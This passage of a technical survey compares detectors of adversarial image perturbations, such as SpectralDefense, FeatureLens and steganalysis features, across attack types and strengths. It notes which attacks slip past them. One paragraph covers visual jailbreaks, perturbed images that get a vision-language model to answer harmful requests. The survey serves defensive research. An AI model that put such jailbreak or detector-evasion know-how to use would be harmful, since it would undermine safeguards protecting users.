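| 0.05 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 100% | 0.9% |
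| 0.30 | 77 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 102 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 128 | 100% | 99.9% |

The detector flagged none of the 10,000 clean test images, so its true false positive rate on MNIST is probably below 0.03%. But a low rate is unusually easy to achieve on MNIST, because most of each image is pure black and the filter predicts black pixels perfectly. A photograph of grass would leave large residuals even without an attack.

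Even on MNIST, the detector missed every attack at 13 grey levels, which would be a strong perturbation for photographs. Digit classifiers tolerate larger changes. The normal network's accuracy reached zero only at an ε of 0.17, and at that strength the detector caught nearly all the attacks.

Attacks on the adversarially trained network were much harder to detect. Schöttle and colleagues found that these perturbations changed pixels more uniformly, which kept them closer to the filter's predictions. This is consistent with a later finding by Yin and colleagues that perturbations against adversarially trained classifiers were mostly low-frequency.

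Adversarial training and the detector complement each other, because the attacks strong enough to fool the adversarially trained network are also easier to detect. When Schöttle and colleagues passed only the unflagged images to the classifier, the combined accuracy never fell below 96% with the adversarially trained network, or below 50% with the normal one, at any ε. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

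Photographs need a richer description of the residuals. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, took two sets of measurements from steganalysis:

- SPAM, with 686 features, records how likely each difference between neighbouring pixels is, given the two differences before it. It does this in eight directions and uses only differences from −3 to 3 grey levels.
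- The Spatial Rich Model, or SRM, has 34,671 features. It computes residuals with 45 different predictors, rounds them to a few levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs.

An ensemble of simple linear classifiers then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones. Liu and colleagues attacked VGG16 using 40,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping 10,000 for the final test. They trained a separate detector for each attack.

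| Attack | SPAM detection rate | SPAM false positive rate | SRM detection rate | SRM false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 grey levels | 97.1% | 2.9% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| FGSM, 2 grey levels | 94.3% | 5.1% | 97.9% | 2.4% |
| BIM, 8 grey levels | 96.0% | 3.9% | 98.1% | 2.0% |
| BIM, 2 grey levels | 94.1% | 6.0% | 97.0% | 3.3% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 14.5% | 94.9% | 5.6% |
| C&W | 67.8% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |

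The results at 2 grey levels are far better than total gradient energy would allow, probably because SPAM and SRM use the pattern of small differences instead of their sum. SPAM ignores any difference larger than 3, so it concentrates on smooth areas.

FGSM also leaves a peculiar pattern in the differences between neighbouring pixels. If it moves every pixel up or down by exactly 2 levels, each difference changes by −4, 0 or 4. A trained detector could learn to recognise this pattern without measuring how much noise there is.

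Each detector learns a specific pattern, but Liu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, so their results don't show how it would handle a different one. They suggest running a series of detectors, one per common attack. Each would add false positives, and even SRM's best false-positive rate of 1.1% is about a hundred times the 0.01% needed in the earlier example where one image in 10,000 is attacked.

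Minimal-distortion attacks are still the hardest to detect. On C&W, SPAM wrongly flagged nearly a third of clean images and missed nearly a third of attacked ones. Liu and colleagues improved both sets of features by giving more weight to the pixels an attack would probably change, which raised SRM's detection rate on C&W to 93.4% and cut its false positive rate to 7.7%. They found those pixels by using the network's gradients or running the attack themselves, so the improved versions no longer rely on the image alone.

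Their method also performs less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the small size of the images. A 28 × 28 digit has only 784 pixels from which to estimate hundreds of probabilities. The simple filter of Schöttle and colleagues avoids this problem because it estimates only one average.

### Combining edge and frequency features

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, went back to a short list of measurements and aimed for a detector that works across attacks. It reduces each image to 51 numbers:

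- 39 describe gradients from Sobel filters. Three are the mean, spread and entropy (a measure of disorder), and the other 36 form a histogram of edge directions.
- Nine describe the Fourier spectrum, including the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies.
- Two describe edges and texture. One is edge density, and the other is the average response to a set of striped filters.
- One measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

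A small classifier labels each image as clean or attacked. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The attacked images came from three attacks, FGSM, PGD and C&W, and from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures. They used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy was 97.8% to 99.9%.

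The more useful test uses attacks that the detector was not trained on. These figures are each detector's average accuracy on those attacks and on a mixed test set containing all four attacks. Where the individual figures allow a check, including the mixed set makes little difference to the average.

| Trained on | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
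| PGD | 97.3% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| C&W | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| DAmageNet | 97.9% | 93.8% | 98.1% |

By these averages, the SVM transfers better than XGBoost, with a mean of 96.9% against 95.2%. XGBoost has the higher AUC, and Yang and colleagues rate it best overall.

The lowest result was 86.2%, for the neural network trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC on the same test was 99.2%, so it ranked nearly all attacked images above clean ones but had its threshold in the wrong place. Finding a better threshold would take examples of the new attack, which a defender may not have.

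The C&W results are surprisingly good. All three FeatureLens classifiers reached at least 98.4% accuracy on this attack, while SRM, with nearly 700 times as many features, reached about 90% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The C&W attack may have been set to produce larger perturbations, or the clean and attacked images may have differed in some other way, such as how they were resized or saved. A detector that relied on such a difference would also transfer well between attacks. Passing clean images through the whole attack procedure with zero perturbation would rule out this second explanation.

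The detector did less well in a further test by Yang and colleagues, which used visual jailbreaks. These are perturbed images that, together with a harmful text request, get a vision-language model to produce answers it should refuse. Accuracy was 86.8% at ε = 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255 and 94.8% at 64/255, and it reached 98.2% only when the perturbation had no limit. Even at 16/255, which is already a strong attack for a photograph, the detector got about one image in eight wrong. The individual figures are rough, because each strength had 500 clean and 500 attacked images and only a fifth of them were used for testing.

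Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear boundary in feature space can separate clean images from attacked ones. The boundary they construct lies halfway between one image and its attacked copy, so the boundary would change from image to image. A single boundary for all images requires assuming that attacks shift the features by more than clean images differ from each other, which is what a test of the detector has to establish.

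It is still unclear how much the edge features contribute. In the XGBoost classifier, the most important features included the share of energy at middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum and one of the 36 edge directions. It is odd that a single direction ranked so high, because random pixel noise has no preferred direction. Such rankings are also unreliable when features overlap. For instance, the three energy shares add up to one, so the middle-frequency share partly reflects the high-frequency share.

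When Yang and colleagues removed the 14 features that contributed least, performance fell by about 5%. This shows that the weaker features carried some information, but it doesn't separate the contribution of edges from that of frequencies. Of the 51 features, 40 measure edges (edge density and the 39 gradient features) and nine come from the spectrum. A direct comparison would require training one classifier on the 40 edge features and another on the nine spectral features, then testing both on attacks not used to train either.

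## Tests of trained frequency detectors, and the attack strengths they miss

The image-only version of SpectralDefense, which Harder and colleagues published in 2021, is trained on the magnitude spectrum alone, with no edge features, so its results show how much the frequencies contribute by themselves. It did very well on the attacks that were standard at the time. Later tests on weaker attacks and larger photographs have shown how much those results depended on attack strength.

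### How SpectralDefense works

Harder and colleagues began with a VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked each test image that it labelled correctly and kept only the images on which the attack succeeded. This left about 8,000 pairs, each with a clean image and its attacked copy. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

The detector processes each image in four steps:

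1. It applies the discrete Fourier transform to the red, green and blue channels separately.
2. It keeps the magnitude of each result and discards the phase.
3. It writes the magnitudes out as a single list of 3,072 numbers. Because of the mirroring described earlier, only 1,542 of them are distinct.
4. It passes the list to a logistic regression.

A logistic regression multiplies each magnitude Mⱼ by a learned weight wⱼ, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

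p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σ wⱼMⱼ)))

Training adjusts the weights so that p is high for attacked images and low for clean ones.

This detector has an advantage over a single score such as gradient energy because its weights can be negative. A photograph of a hedge has large magnitudes at nearly all frequencies. The detector could use some of those magnitudes to estimate how much fine detail the image should have, and respond only to the excess.

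Harder and colleagues also tried other classifiers on the same magnitudes. On FGSM, logistic regression reached 98.1% accuracy and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 97.8%. A method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours reached only 72.5%. Logistic regression classifies images using a weighted sum of the magnitudes, so FGSM must shift them in much the same direction across images.

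### Results on five attacks

Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD used an ε of 0.03, a little under 8 grey levels. The table also includes AUCs for CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. The paper doesn't report the false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its accuracies and detection rates. Half of the test images were clean, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images the detector let through.

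| Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.5% | 2.3% | 98.4% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 93.5% | 6.5% | 94.1% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 53.2% | 35–40% | 62.3% |
| C&W | 56.1% | 51.0% | 42% | 54.8% |

(The range for DeepFool is there because its published accuracy and precision don't quite agree.)

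The detector distinguishes images attacked with FGSM, BIM or PGD from clean images well, but its false positive rate of 2% to 7% is far too high if attacks are rare. On C&W it is not much better than guessing, since it flags 51% of attacked images and 42% of clean ones.

### Why minimal-distortion attacks escape

FGSM, BIM and PGD tend to use most of their allowed ε, even when a much smaller change would have fooled the network. DeepFool and C&W search for that smaller change, so they add less noise. The trace in the spectrum shrinks faster than the noise.

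At each frequency, the noise adds a complex number n to the image's own value F. The direction of n is random, so it lengthens F about as often as it shortens it. If n is small compared with F, the magnitude rises on average by only about

|n|² / (4|F|)

Random noise of ±0.03 in one 32 × 32 colour channel has a typical magnitude of 0.96 at every frequency, which raises a clean magnitude of 4 by 1.4% on average. If a minimal-distortion attack changes the whole colour image by an L2 distance of 0.2, spread evenly, each value changes by just under one grey level and the same magnitude rises by 0.02%. The increase is about 70 times smaller than with the random noise, although the perturbation is only about eight times weaker.

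A change this small still has to alter the network's output, so its effect must grow somewhere inside the network. The version of SpectralDefense that uses the network's layers therefore applies the Fourier transform to feature maps, the grids of numbers those layers compute from an image. With Fourier magnitudes from the first two layers, the AUC for DeepFool was 62.1%, about the same as from the image alone. It rose to 74.8% about halfway through the network and 94.8% in the last layers. BIM was already easy to detect in the first layers, at 97.5%.

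DeepFool and C&W do leave traces in the pixels. The Spatial Rich Model from steganalysis detected more than 90% of each from the image alone. Each Fourier magnitude sums over the whole picture, which mixes the noise in a clear sky with the texture of the hedge below it. The Spatial Rich Model compares small groups of neighbouring pixels, so it can detect noise in the smooth areas. But the two tests used different images and attack settings, and some of the gap in detection rates may come from larger perturbations in the Spatial Rich Model test.

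### Why phase fails, and when it doesn't

When Harder and colleagues gave the logistic regression the phases instead of the magnitudes, it failed on every attack, with scores between 50.5% and 52.8%. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably that phase records where the stripes of each pattern lie. If a picture moves sideways by one pixel, with the edge wrapping around, the phase of the fastest horizontal pattern changes by half a turn, while its magnitude stays the same. Photographs have their contents in all sorts of positions, so across many images the phase at most frequencies is close to random. Adding noise to a random phase gives another random phase, so logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the individual phases, can barely distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

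Phase can still be useful to a classifier that compares frequencies with each other. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Raval and colleagues, 2021) trained a small convolutional network, which compares neighbouring values, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and their attacked versions. The network reached 93.4% accuracy on FGSM and 90.9% on PGD from phase alone, about the same as from magnitude alone (91.2% and 91.1%). Phases at neighbouring frequencies are probably related in a natural photograph, and noise disrupts the relationship. The photographs were also much larger than CIFAR-10 images, so the change of classifier may not explain the whole difference.

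### Training on one attack and testing on another

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so a detector should also work on attacks it wasn't trained on. Harder and colleagues trained an image-only detector on each of FGSM, BIM and PGD and tested it on all three. The AUC was between 97.3% and 99.8%, and training on a different attack from the one tested lowered it by at most half a percentage point. A detector trained on BIM detected FGSM attacks better than BIM attacks, presumably because FGSM leaves more noise. Training on either DeepFool or C&W and testing on the other gave AUCs of 55.3% and 59.3%, about as poor as training and testing on the same attack. They didn't test whether detectors trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD can detect DeepFool or C&W, or the reverse.

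FGSM, BIM and PGD all had the same ε in this test, but changing the attack strength matters far more than changing the attack. Lorenz's doctoral dissertation, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, extends the work on SpectralDefense. It trained the image-only detector on AutoAttack at one strength and tested it at another. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained at 8/255 missed about 90% of attacks at 1/255, as expected. A detector trained at 1/255 also missed 93% to 98% of attacks at 8/255, even though these should be much easier to detect.

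That second result means the detector hadn't learned that more high-frequency content makes an attack more likely. With so little signal at 1/255, it may have fitted accidental features of its training images. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the detector trained at 1/255 had an AUC of 91% to 93% at 8/255, but it missed at least 85% of the attacks because its threshold was in the wrong place, as in one of the FeatureLens tests. Training on a mixture of strengths might avoid both problems.

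The detector didn't transfer well between datasets either. After training on CIFAR-10, its AUC for AutoAttack was 67% to 73% on shrunken ImageNet photographs and 46% to 56% on photographs of faces. Lorenz nevertheless describes the transfer as strong because few attacks went undetected, but a detector can also achieve that by flagging every image, clean or attacked. In one of the tests on faces, the detector missed no attacks but had an AUC of 55.7%, which means it also flagged at least 44% of the clean images.

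### How detection falls with attack strength

The most informative test of weak attacks is by Lorenz and colleagues, who applied the Fourier detectors to AutoAttack at five strengths. They attacked wide residual networks, a common type of classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The image-only detector worked best with a random forest.

They report F1 and the share of attacks missed, but not how many clean images the detector flagged. That number can be worked out if the test set had as many clean images as attacked ones. Let R be the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Precision is then R/(R + f), and the formula for F1 becomes

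F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f), so f = 2R/F1 − 1 − R

On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, the detector missed 0.7% of attacks and had an F1 of 87.1%. So R is 0.993, and f = 1.986/0.871 − 1.993 = 0.287, or about 29%. The same calculation gives the other false positive rates for the image-only detector:

| ε | CIFAR-10: attacks that succeed | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false positive rate | ImageNet: attacks that succeed | ImageNet: detection rate | ImageNet: false positive rate |
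|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% | 13% | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 77.3% | 41% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 53.3% | 41% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that the detector is 99.3% accurate on ImageNet at 8/255, but that figure is the detection rate. The detector also flagged 29% of clean images, so its accuracy was about 85%. At 2/255 it flagged 72% of attacked images and 67% of clean ones, for an accuracy of about 52%.

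The missed shares are all consistent with 300 attacked test images, which puts a margin of error of about five percentage points on the 72%. The published results also contain some errors. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, they list an F1 of 94.8% with 15% of attacks missed, but missing 15% limits F1 to at most 91.9%, even with no false positives. The random forest figures in the table don't have this contradiction.

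A different threshold would improve the result at 8/255. Lorenz later reported an AUC of 97% for the same attack and strength on ImageNet. At that AUC, if the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, the detector could misclassify about 9% of each, instead of 29% of one and 1% of the other. No threshold would make the detector useful at 1/255, where it flags clean and attacked images almost equally often.

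#### Weak attacks that still work

Harder and colleagues pointed out that when ε is very low, detection is hard but few attacks succeed. This was true on CIFAR-10, where half of the attacks failed at 1/255, but on ImageNet 99.9% succeeded at the same strength. Lorenz and colleagues leave open why the datasets differ. One possible explanation is that, in the linear model described earlier, the shift in a unit's output grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

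Rounding sets a lower limit on useful attack strengths. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so a change of less than half a level disappears when the image is saved. Lorenz and colleagues therefore consider strengths below 0.5/255 unrealistic. In practice the limit is one grey level, the smallest change a file can store. On ImageNet, an attack limited to changes of one grey level succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the image-only detector does no better than guessing. The success rate could be slightly lower on saved files, because rounding would remove some of the smaller changes.

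An attacker needs far less than an ε of 8/255 to fool a normally trained network. AutoAttack doesn't try to minimise the perturbation, because it is designed to test whether any perturbation within the limit can fool a defended classifier. Lorenz argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 changes images so much that even simple detectors find it, and that researchers should stop using this setting as a benchmark. The sweep supports that view for tests of detectors, because a high detection rate at 8/255 is little evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who uses 2/255 and fools the classifier just as often.

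#### Reading the network helps on ImageNet

Lorenz and colleagues ran the same sweep with the version of the detector that uses the magnitude spectra of the network's feature maps. The false positive rates come from the same formula.

| ε | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false positive rate | ImageNet: detection rate | ImageNet: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 2% | 98.7% | 5% |
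| 4/255 | 95.0% | 2% | 97.3% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 95.0% | 26% | 83.3% | 19% |
| 1/255 | 62.7% | 38% | 69.3% | 35% |
| 0.5/255 | 48.0% | 8% | 59.0% | 41% |

(The 8% in the last row breaks the pattern and may come from a misprint.)

Giving the detector access to the network raises its accuracy on ImageNet from about 52% to 82% at ε = 2/255. On CIFAR-10, access makes little difference at that strength, and at 1/255 the image-only detector is slightly better. Even with access to the network, the detector flags about a third of clean ImageNet photographs when ε is 1/255.

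#### Which part of AutoAttack the detectors find

In its standard mode, AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and passes an image on only if the previous attack failed. The first attack, a variant of PGD, nearly always succeeds against an undefended network, so AutoAttack results are largely results for PGD.

Lorenz also tested the four attacks separately at 8/255. The image-only detector had AUCs of at least 95% for both PGD variants on both datasets. For Square Attack, its AUC was 87% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. For FAB, a minimal-distortion attack, its AUC was 73% on CIFAR-10 but 50% on ImageNet, which is chance level, so an attacker could evade the detector on ImageNet by running FAB alone.

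#### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

In Lorenz's results, frequency detectors do better than expected on attacks against adversarially trained classifiers, even though these perturbations are mostly low-frequency. AutoAttack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier on only 27% of images, and on those the image-only random forest had an AUC of 98%, compared with about 99% when the classifier was trained normally. The AUC of logistic regression fell more, from about 97% to 90%. The losses may be this small because a trained detector isn't limited to high frequencies and can learn whatever change the attack makes.

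C&W attacks were easier to detect when the classifier had been adversarially trained, with the random forest's AUC rising from 50% to 66%. Such a classifier is harder to fool, so even a minimal-distortion attack like C&W has to change the image more.

### Larger photographs

Lorenz also varied image size while keeping AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives AUCs for the image-only random forest. Lorenz used a different network for the full-size ImageNet photographs than for the smaller ones.

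| Image width | AutoAttack, ImageNet | AutoAttack, faces | DeepFool, ImageNet | C&W, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 88.0% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 pixels | 89.5% | 92.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 128 pixels | 93.3% | 99.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Full size | 97.2% | not tested | 49.3% | 49.3% |

AutoAttack gets easier to detect as images get larger. A larger version of the same photograph spreads its outlines over more pixels, so neighbouring pixels differ less, while the attack's noise in each pixel stays equally strong.

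Image size isn't the only difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that affects detection. At 32 × 32 pixels, with the same type of network and the same ε, Lorenz's detector had an AUC of about 99% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on ImageNet. What the pictures contain and how their makers shrank them must therefore matter a great deal, which could explain why CIFAR-10 was easier than full-size ImageNet in the strength sweep despite its smaller images.

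Larger images favour the attacker in minimal-distortion attacks. An L2 distance of 0.2, spread evenly, changes each value by just under one grey level in a 32 × 32 image, as in the earlier example, but by a tenth of a grey level in a 299 × 299 photograph. Rounding would erase the smaller change, so an attacker who has to save the image would need to make larger changes to fewer pixels.

Shah and colleagues found the same contrast with their convolutional network, which combined phase, magnitude and local entropy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 72.6% on DeepFool and 62.6% on C&W, higher than that of logistic regression. On ImageNet, its accuracy dropped to 51.8% on DeepFool and 50.7% on C&W, but stayed high on FGSM and PGD, at 98.8% and 96.7%.

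They blame the smaller change per pixel, which they measured as the sum of all pixel changes divided by the sum of all pixel values. This ratio fell from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet by a factor of 3.6 for DeepFool and 15 for C&W. A decrease is plausible, but the FGSM results cast doubt on the measurements. FGSM had the same ε on both datasets, so its ratio should have stayed about the same, yet it fell by nearly half. Its ratio on CIFAR-10 was also only about 0.1%, when an ε of 0.03 should give roughly 6% on images of medium brightness.

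Shah and colleagues had only 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but Lorenz's results suggest that more examples probably would not have helped a detector based on the magnitude spectrum. With 44,000 images for training and 8,000 for testing, Lorenz's image-only detector still had an AUC of 50% for DeepFool on ImageNet. Access to the network helped only a little. In Lorenz's main ImageNet test, the version with access to the network had AUCs of 58% to 63% on DeepFool and C&W, compared with the 92% and 93% that Harder and colleagues had reached on CIFAR-10 using the phases of feature maps.

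### Amplifying the high frequencies

If an attack's trace is clearest at high frequencies, strengthening those frequencies before detection might make it easier to find. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *FAD*, built a detector on this idea. FAD first applies a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with an average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). It then doubles the differences, reverses the transform to get a sharper image, and passes that image to a 16-layer neural network, which classifies it as clean or as attacked at one of three strengths.

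The attack strengths are ε = 1, 2 and 8, where ε limits the L2 distance rather than the change to each pixel value. Converting these strengths to grey levels is risky because the pixel scale is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report L2 distances above 32 for attacks with an L∞ limit, including some at 8/255. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 in a 224 × 224 colour image cannot exceed an L2 distance of about 12, so they must have used a different scale.

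FAD assigned 99.63% of test images to the right level. The images came from ten ImageNet classes, and the attacks were generated with AutoAttack on the same network as the training attacks. The amplification contributed very little, since accuracy was 99.39% without it. The test set had 410 attacked images at each strength and probably as many clean ones, so the gap is about four images. Yang and colleagues also trained each model five times and kept the best, so a gap this small could easily be chance. The amplification doubles the differences, which is a fixed linear operation, and the network's first layers could probably learn something similar.

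Removing the differences altogether lowered accuracy to 95.79%. The finest detail helps, but the network still classifies most images correctly without it. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks leaves a quarter of the energy of independent noise, and the network can also use patterns at lower frequencies.

Another version of FAD was trained on images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations. It recognised clean images and the strongest AutoAttack and PGD attacks well, but did poorly on the weaker ones. Strong perturbations apparently resemble random noise closely enough that the detector treats the two alike. To detect weak perturbations, it needed to learn patterns specific to the attack.

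Those patterns don't seem to carry over to other networks. FAD's training attacks all targeted a classifier called ResNet-34, and it classified at least 98.8% of AutoAttack images correctly when they targeted that network. When the equivalent attacks targeted GoogLeNet, FAD recognised more than 95% at the highest strength but at most 3% at the two lower strengths. It also found under 1% of attacks on a network that divides images into regions, until Yang and colleagues retrained it on such attacks. An image-only detector can therefore depend on which network its training attacks targeted, even though it needs no access to that network when it runs.

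FAD was not trained on C&W either, and its accuracy on that attack was 71.8%. SpectralDefense, trained on the same AutoAttack images, scored below 50%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, mention a detector that combines high-frequency traces with reconstructed edges so that it relies less on a classifier's internal activations. Their own detector still uses those activations. To adapt it to a new classifier, they keep the main part of the detector and train a small component that converts the new network's activations into a form the main part can use.

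## Tests that check whether image edges agree with the network's output

The detectors described so far look for traces of noise in the pixels or in the network's activations. Another approach checks whether the network's output agrees with the edges in the image. If a network outlines a car where the photograph has no edges, something has probably gone wrong, whichever attack caused it. Some networks output maps, and a detector can compare the edges in those maps with the edges in the image. A classifier outputs only a label, so the defender trains a second classifier on edge maps and checks whether the two classifiers agree. Both checks use the network's output, so these are network-reading detectors.

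### Comparing three edge maps of a road scene

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for self-driving cars. The network takes a single road photograph and produces a depth map, which estimates how far away each pixel is, and a segmentation map, which labels each pixel as road, car, person and so on. In a normal scene, the outline of a car appears in the photograph and both maps, because brightness, distance and label all change there. An attack that corrupts the maps should break this agreement.

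The detector works in five steps:

1. It subtracts neighbouring pixels in the photograph, horizontally and vertically, and averages the size of the differences over the three colour channels.
2. It does the same with the depth map, using the inverse of the distance divided by its average over the image.
3. It marks an edge in the segmentation map wherever two neighbouring pixels have different labels.
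4. It computes the structural similarity (SSIM) of each pair of edge maps: image and segmentation, image and depth, segmentation and depth.
5. It compares each similarity with a threshold and flags the photograph if at least two of the three fall below.

Setting the thresholds takes only clean images, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

Even without an attack the three edge maps match poorly, since shadows and textures create image edges that have no counterpart in depth or label. Klingner and colleagues therefore trained the network to make them match better, by adding an edge-consistency term to its usual losses for segmentation and depth:

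J = J_seg + J_depth + 0.003 · J_con

J_con = 1 − average SSIM

The average covers the 3 × 3 patch around every pixel, all three pairs of maps, and both directions. During training, gradients can't pass through the final choice of a label, so this term uses the class probabilities instead.

The effect on clean images was small. Average similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.21 for image and segmentation, from 0.34 to 0.36 for image and depth, and from 0.41 to 0.44 for segmentation and depth. Forcing one pair to agree more strongly usually reduced the agreement of another. Applying a heavier version of the term to image and depth alone raised their similarity to 0.52 but lowered that of segmentation and depth to 0.24.

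### Detection rates by strength

Klingner and colleagues define attack strength as the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. Their strengths of 1 to 32 appear to be in grey levels. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so an FGSM strength of 8 equals an ε of 8/255. PGD can change values by different amounts, so its strength and ε can differ. If its changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, a strength of 8 would need an ε of about 14/255.

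The tests used 200 photographs from KITTI and 500 from Cityscapes, two datasets of images taken from moving cars. All the attacks in the table targeted the segmentation. The thresholds allow a false positive rate of 5%, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than guessing. Orthogonal-PGD is a variant of PGD designed to fool both a network and its detector. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

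| Strength | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Orthogonal-PGD | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KITTI** | | | | | | |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 42% | 28% | 31% | 26% | 49% | 6% |
| 8 | 97% | 74% | 71% | 62% | 96% | 12% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 32 | 100% | 99% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Cityscapes** | | | | | | |
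| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 43% | 38% | 37% | 37% | 49% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 85% | 89% | 99% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On KITTI, the detector is close to useless at strengths 1 and 2 and misses most attacks at strength 4. At strength 8 it still misses 26% to 38% of attacks, depending on which of the three iterative methods is used. Klingner and colleagues write that it reliably detects all perturbations from strength 8 upwards, but this holds only for the attacks on Cityscapes. Attacks on the depth map alone are even harder to detect. The detector catches 16% of PGD attacks at strength 4 and 64% at strength 8.

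The paper doesn't explain why Cityscapes is so much easier. The segmentation part of the network was trained on Cityscapes, so its outputs on clean Cityscapes images may follow the image edges more closely and vary less from image to image.

A false positive rate of 5% is high for a car. At 20 frames per second, the system would raise an average of one false alarm per second on clean video, although the alarms would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. The thresholds were set to give 5% on the same KITTI validation images used to measure it, so the rate could be higher on new roads or with new cameras.

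### Does the detector respond to wrong outputs or to noise?

The detector flagged Gaussian noise almost as often as FGSM (96% against 97% at strength 8 on KITTI), even though the noise is random and doesn't target the network. This may only be because random noise can also make a network's outputs unreliable. But two of the three comparisons use the image's edge map, and two votes are enough for an alarm, so noise that changes the image's edges could trigger the detector even if both output maps stayed the same.

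The formula for structural similarity indicates how easily this could happen. For two small patches a and b of the edge maps it is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂))

where μ is the average of a patch, σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances, σₐ_b is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. On a perfectly smooth piece of road, both edge maps are blank and the similarity is 1. Now add independent noise of ±ε to the photograph and leave the network's output alone. The image's edge map then has an average of ε and a variance of ε²/3, while the other map is still blank. The similarity falls as follows:

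| ε in grey levels | Similarity on a smooth patch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.01 |

These values are calculated for an ideal patch. Real photographs are much less regular, as the low similarities on clean images show. But the calculated values fall most steeply between 1 and 8 grey levels, the same range where the measured detection rates rise.

Some of the variants that Klingner and colleagues tried with FGSM point the same way.

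| Version of the detector | KITTI, strength 4 | KITTI, strength 8 | Cityscapes, strength 4 | Cityscapes, strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the consistency term in training | 35% | 70% | 82% | 100% |
| Average difference instead of SSIM | 15% | 58% | 45% | 100% |
| Binary edges | 12% | 38% | 27% | 86% |
| Image and depth only | not reported | not reported | 97% | 100% |
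| Image and segmentation only | not reported | not reported | 98% | 100% |

The binary version keeps the strongest 5% of the differences in the image and the depth map and sets the rest to zero. This preserves most real outlines but removes faint noise in smooth areas, and detection at strength 8 on KITTI drops from 97% to 38%. If corrupted outlines in the output were the main signal, binary edges should have done better. A single comparison between the image and one output map also works nearly as well as the vote. The paper doesn't give a separate result for comparing segmentation with depth. That is the only comparison that leaves out the image's edges, so it would show how much the outputs contribute by themselves.

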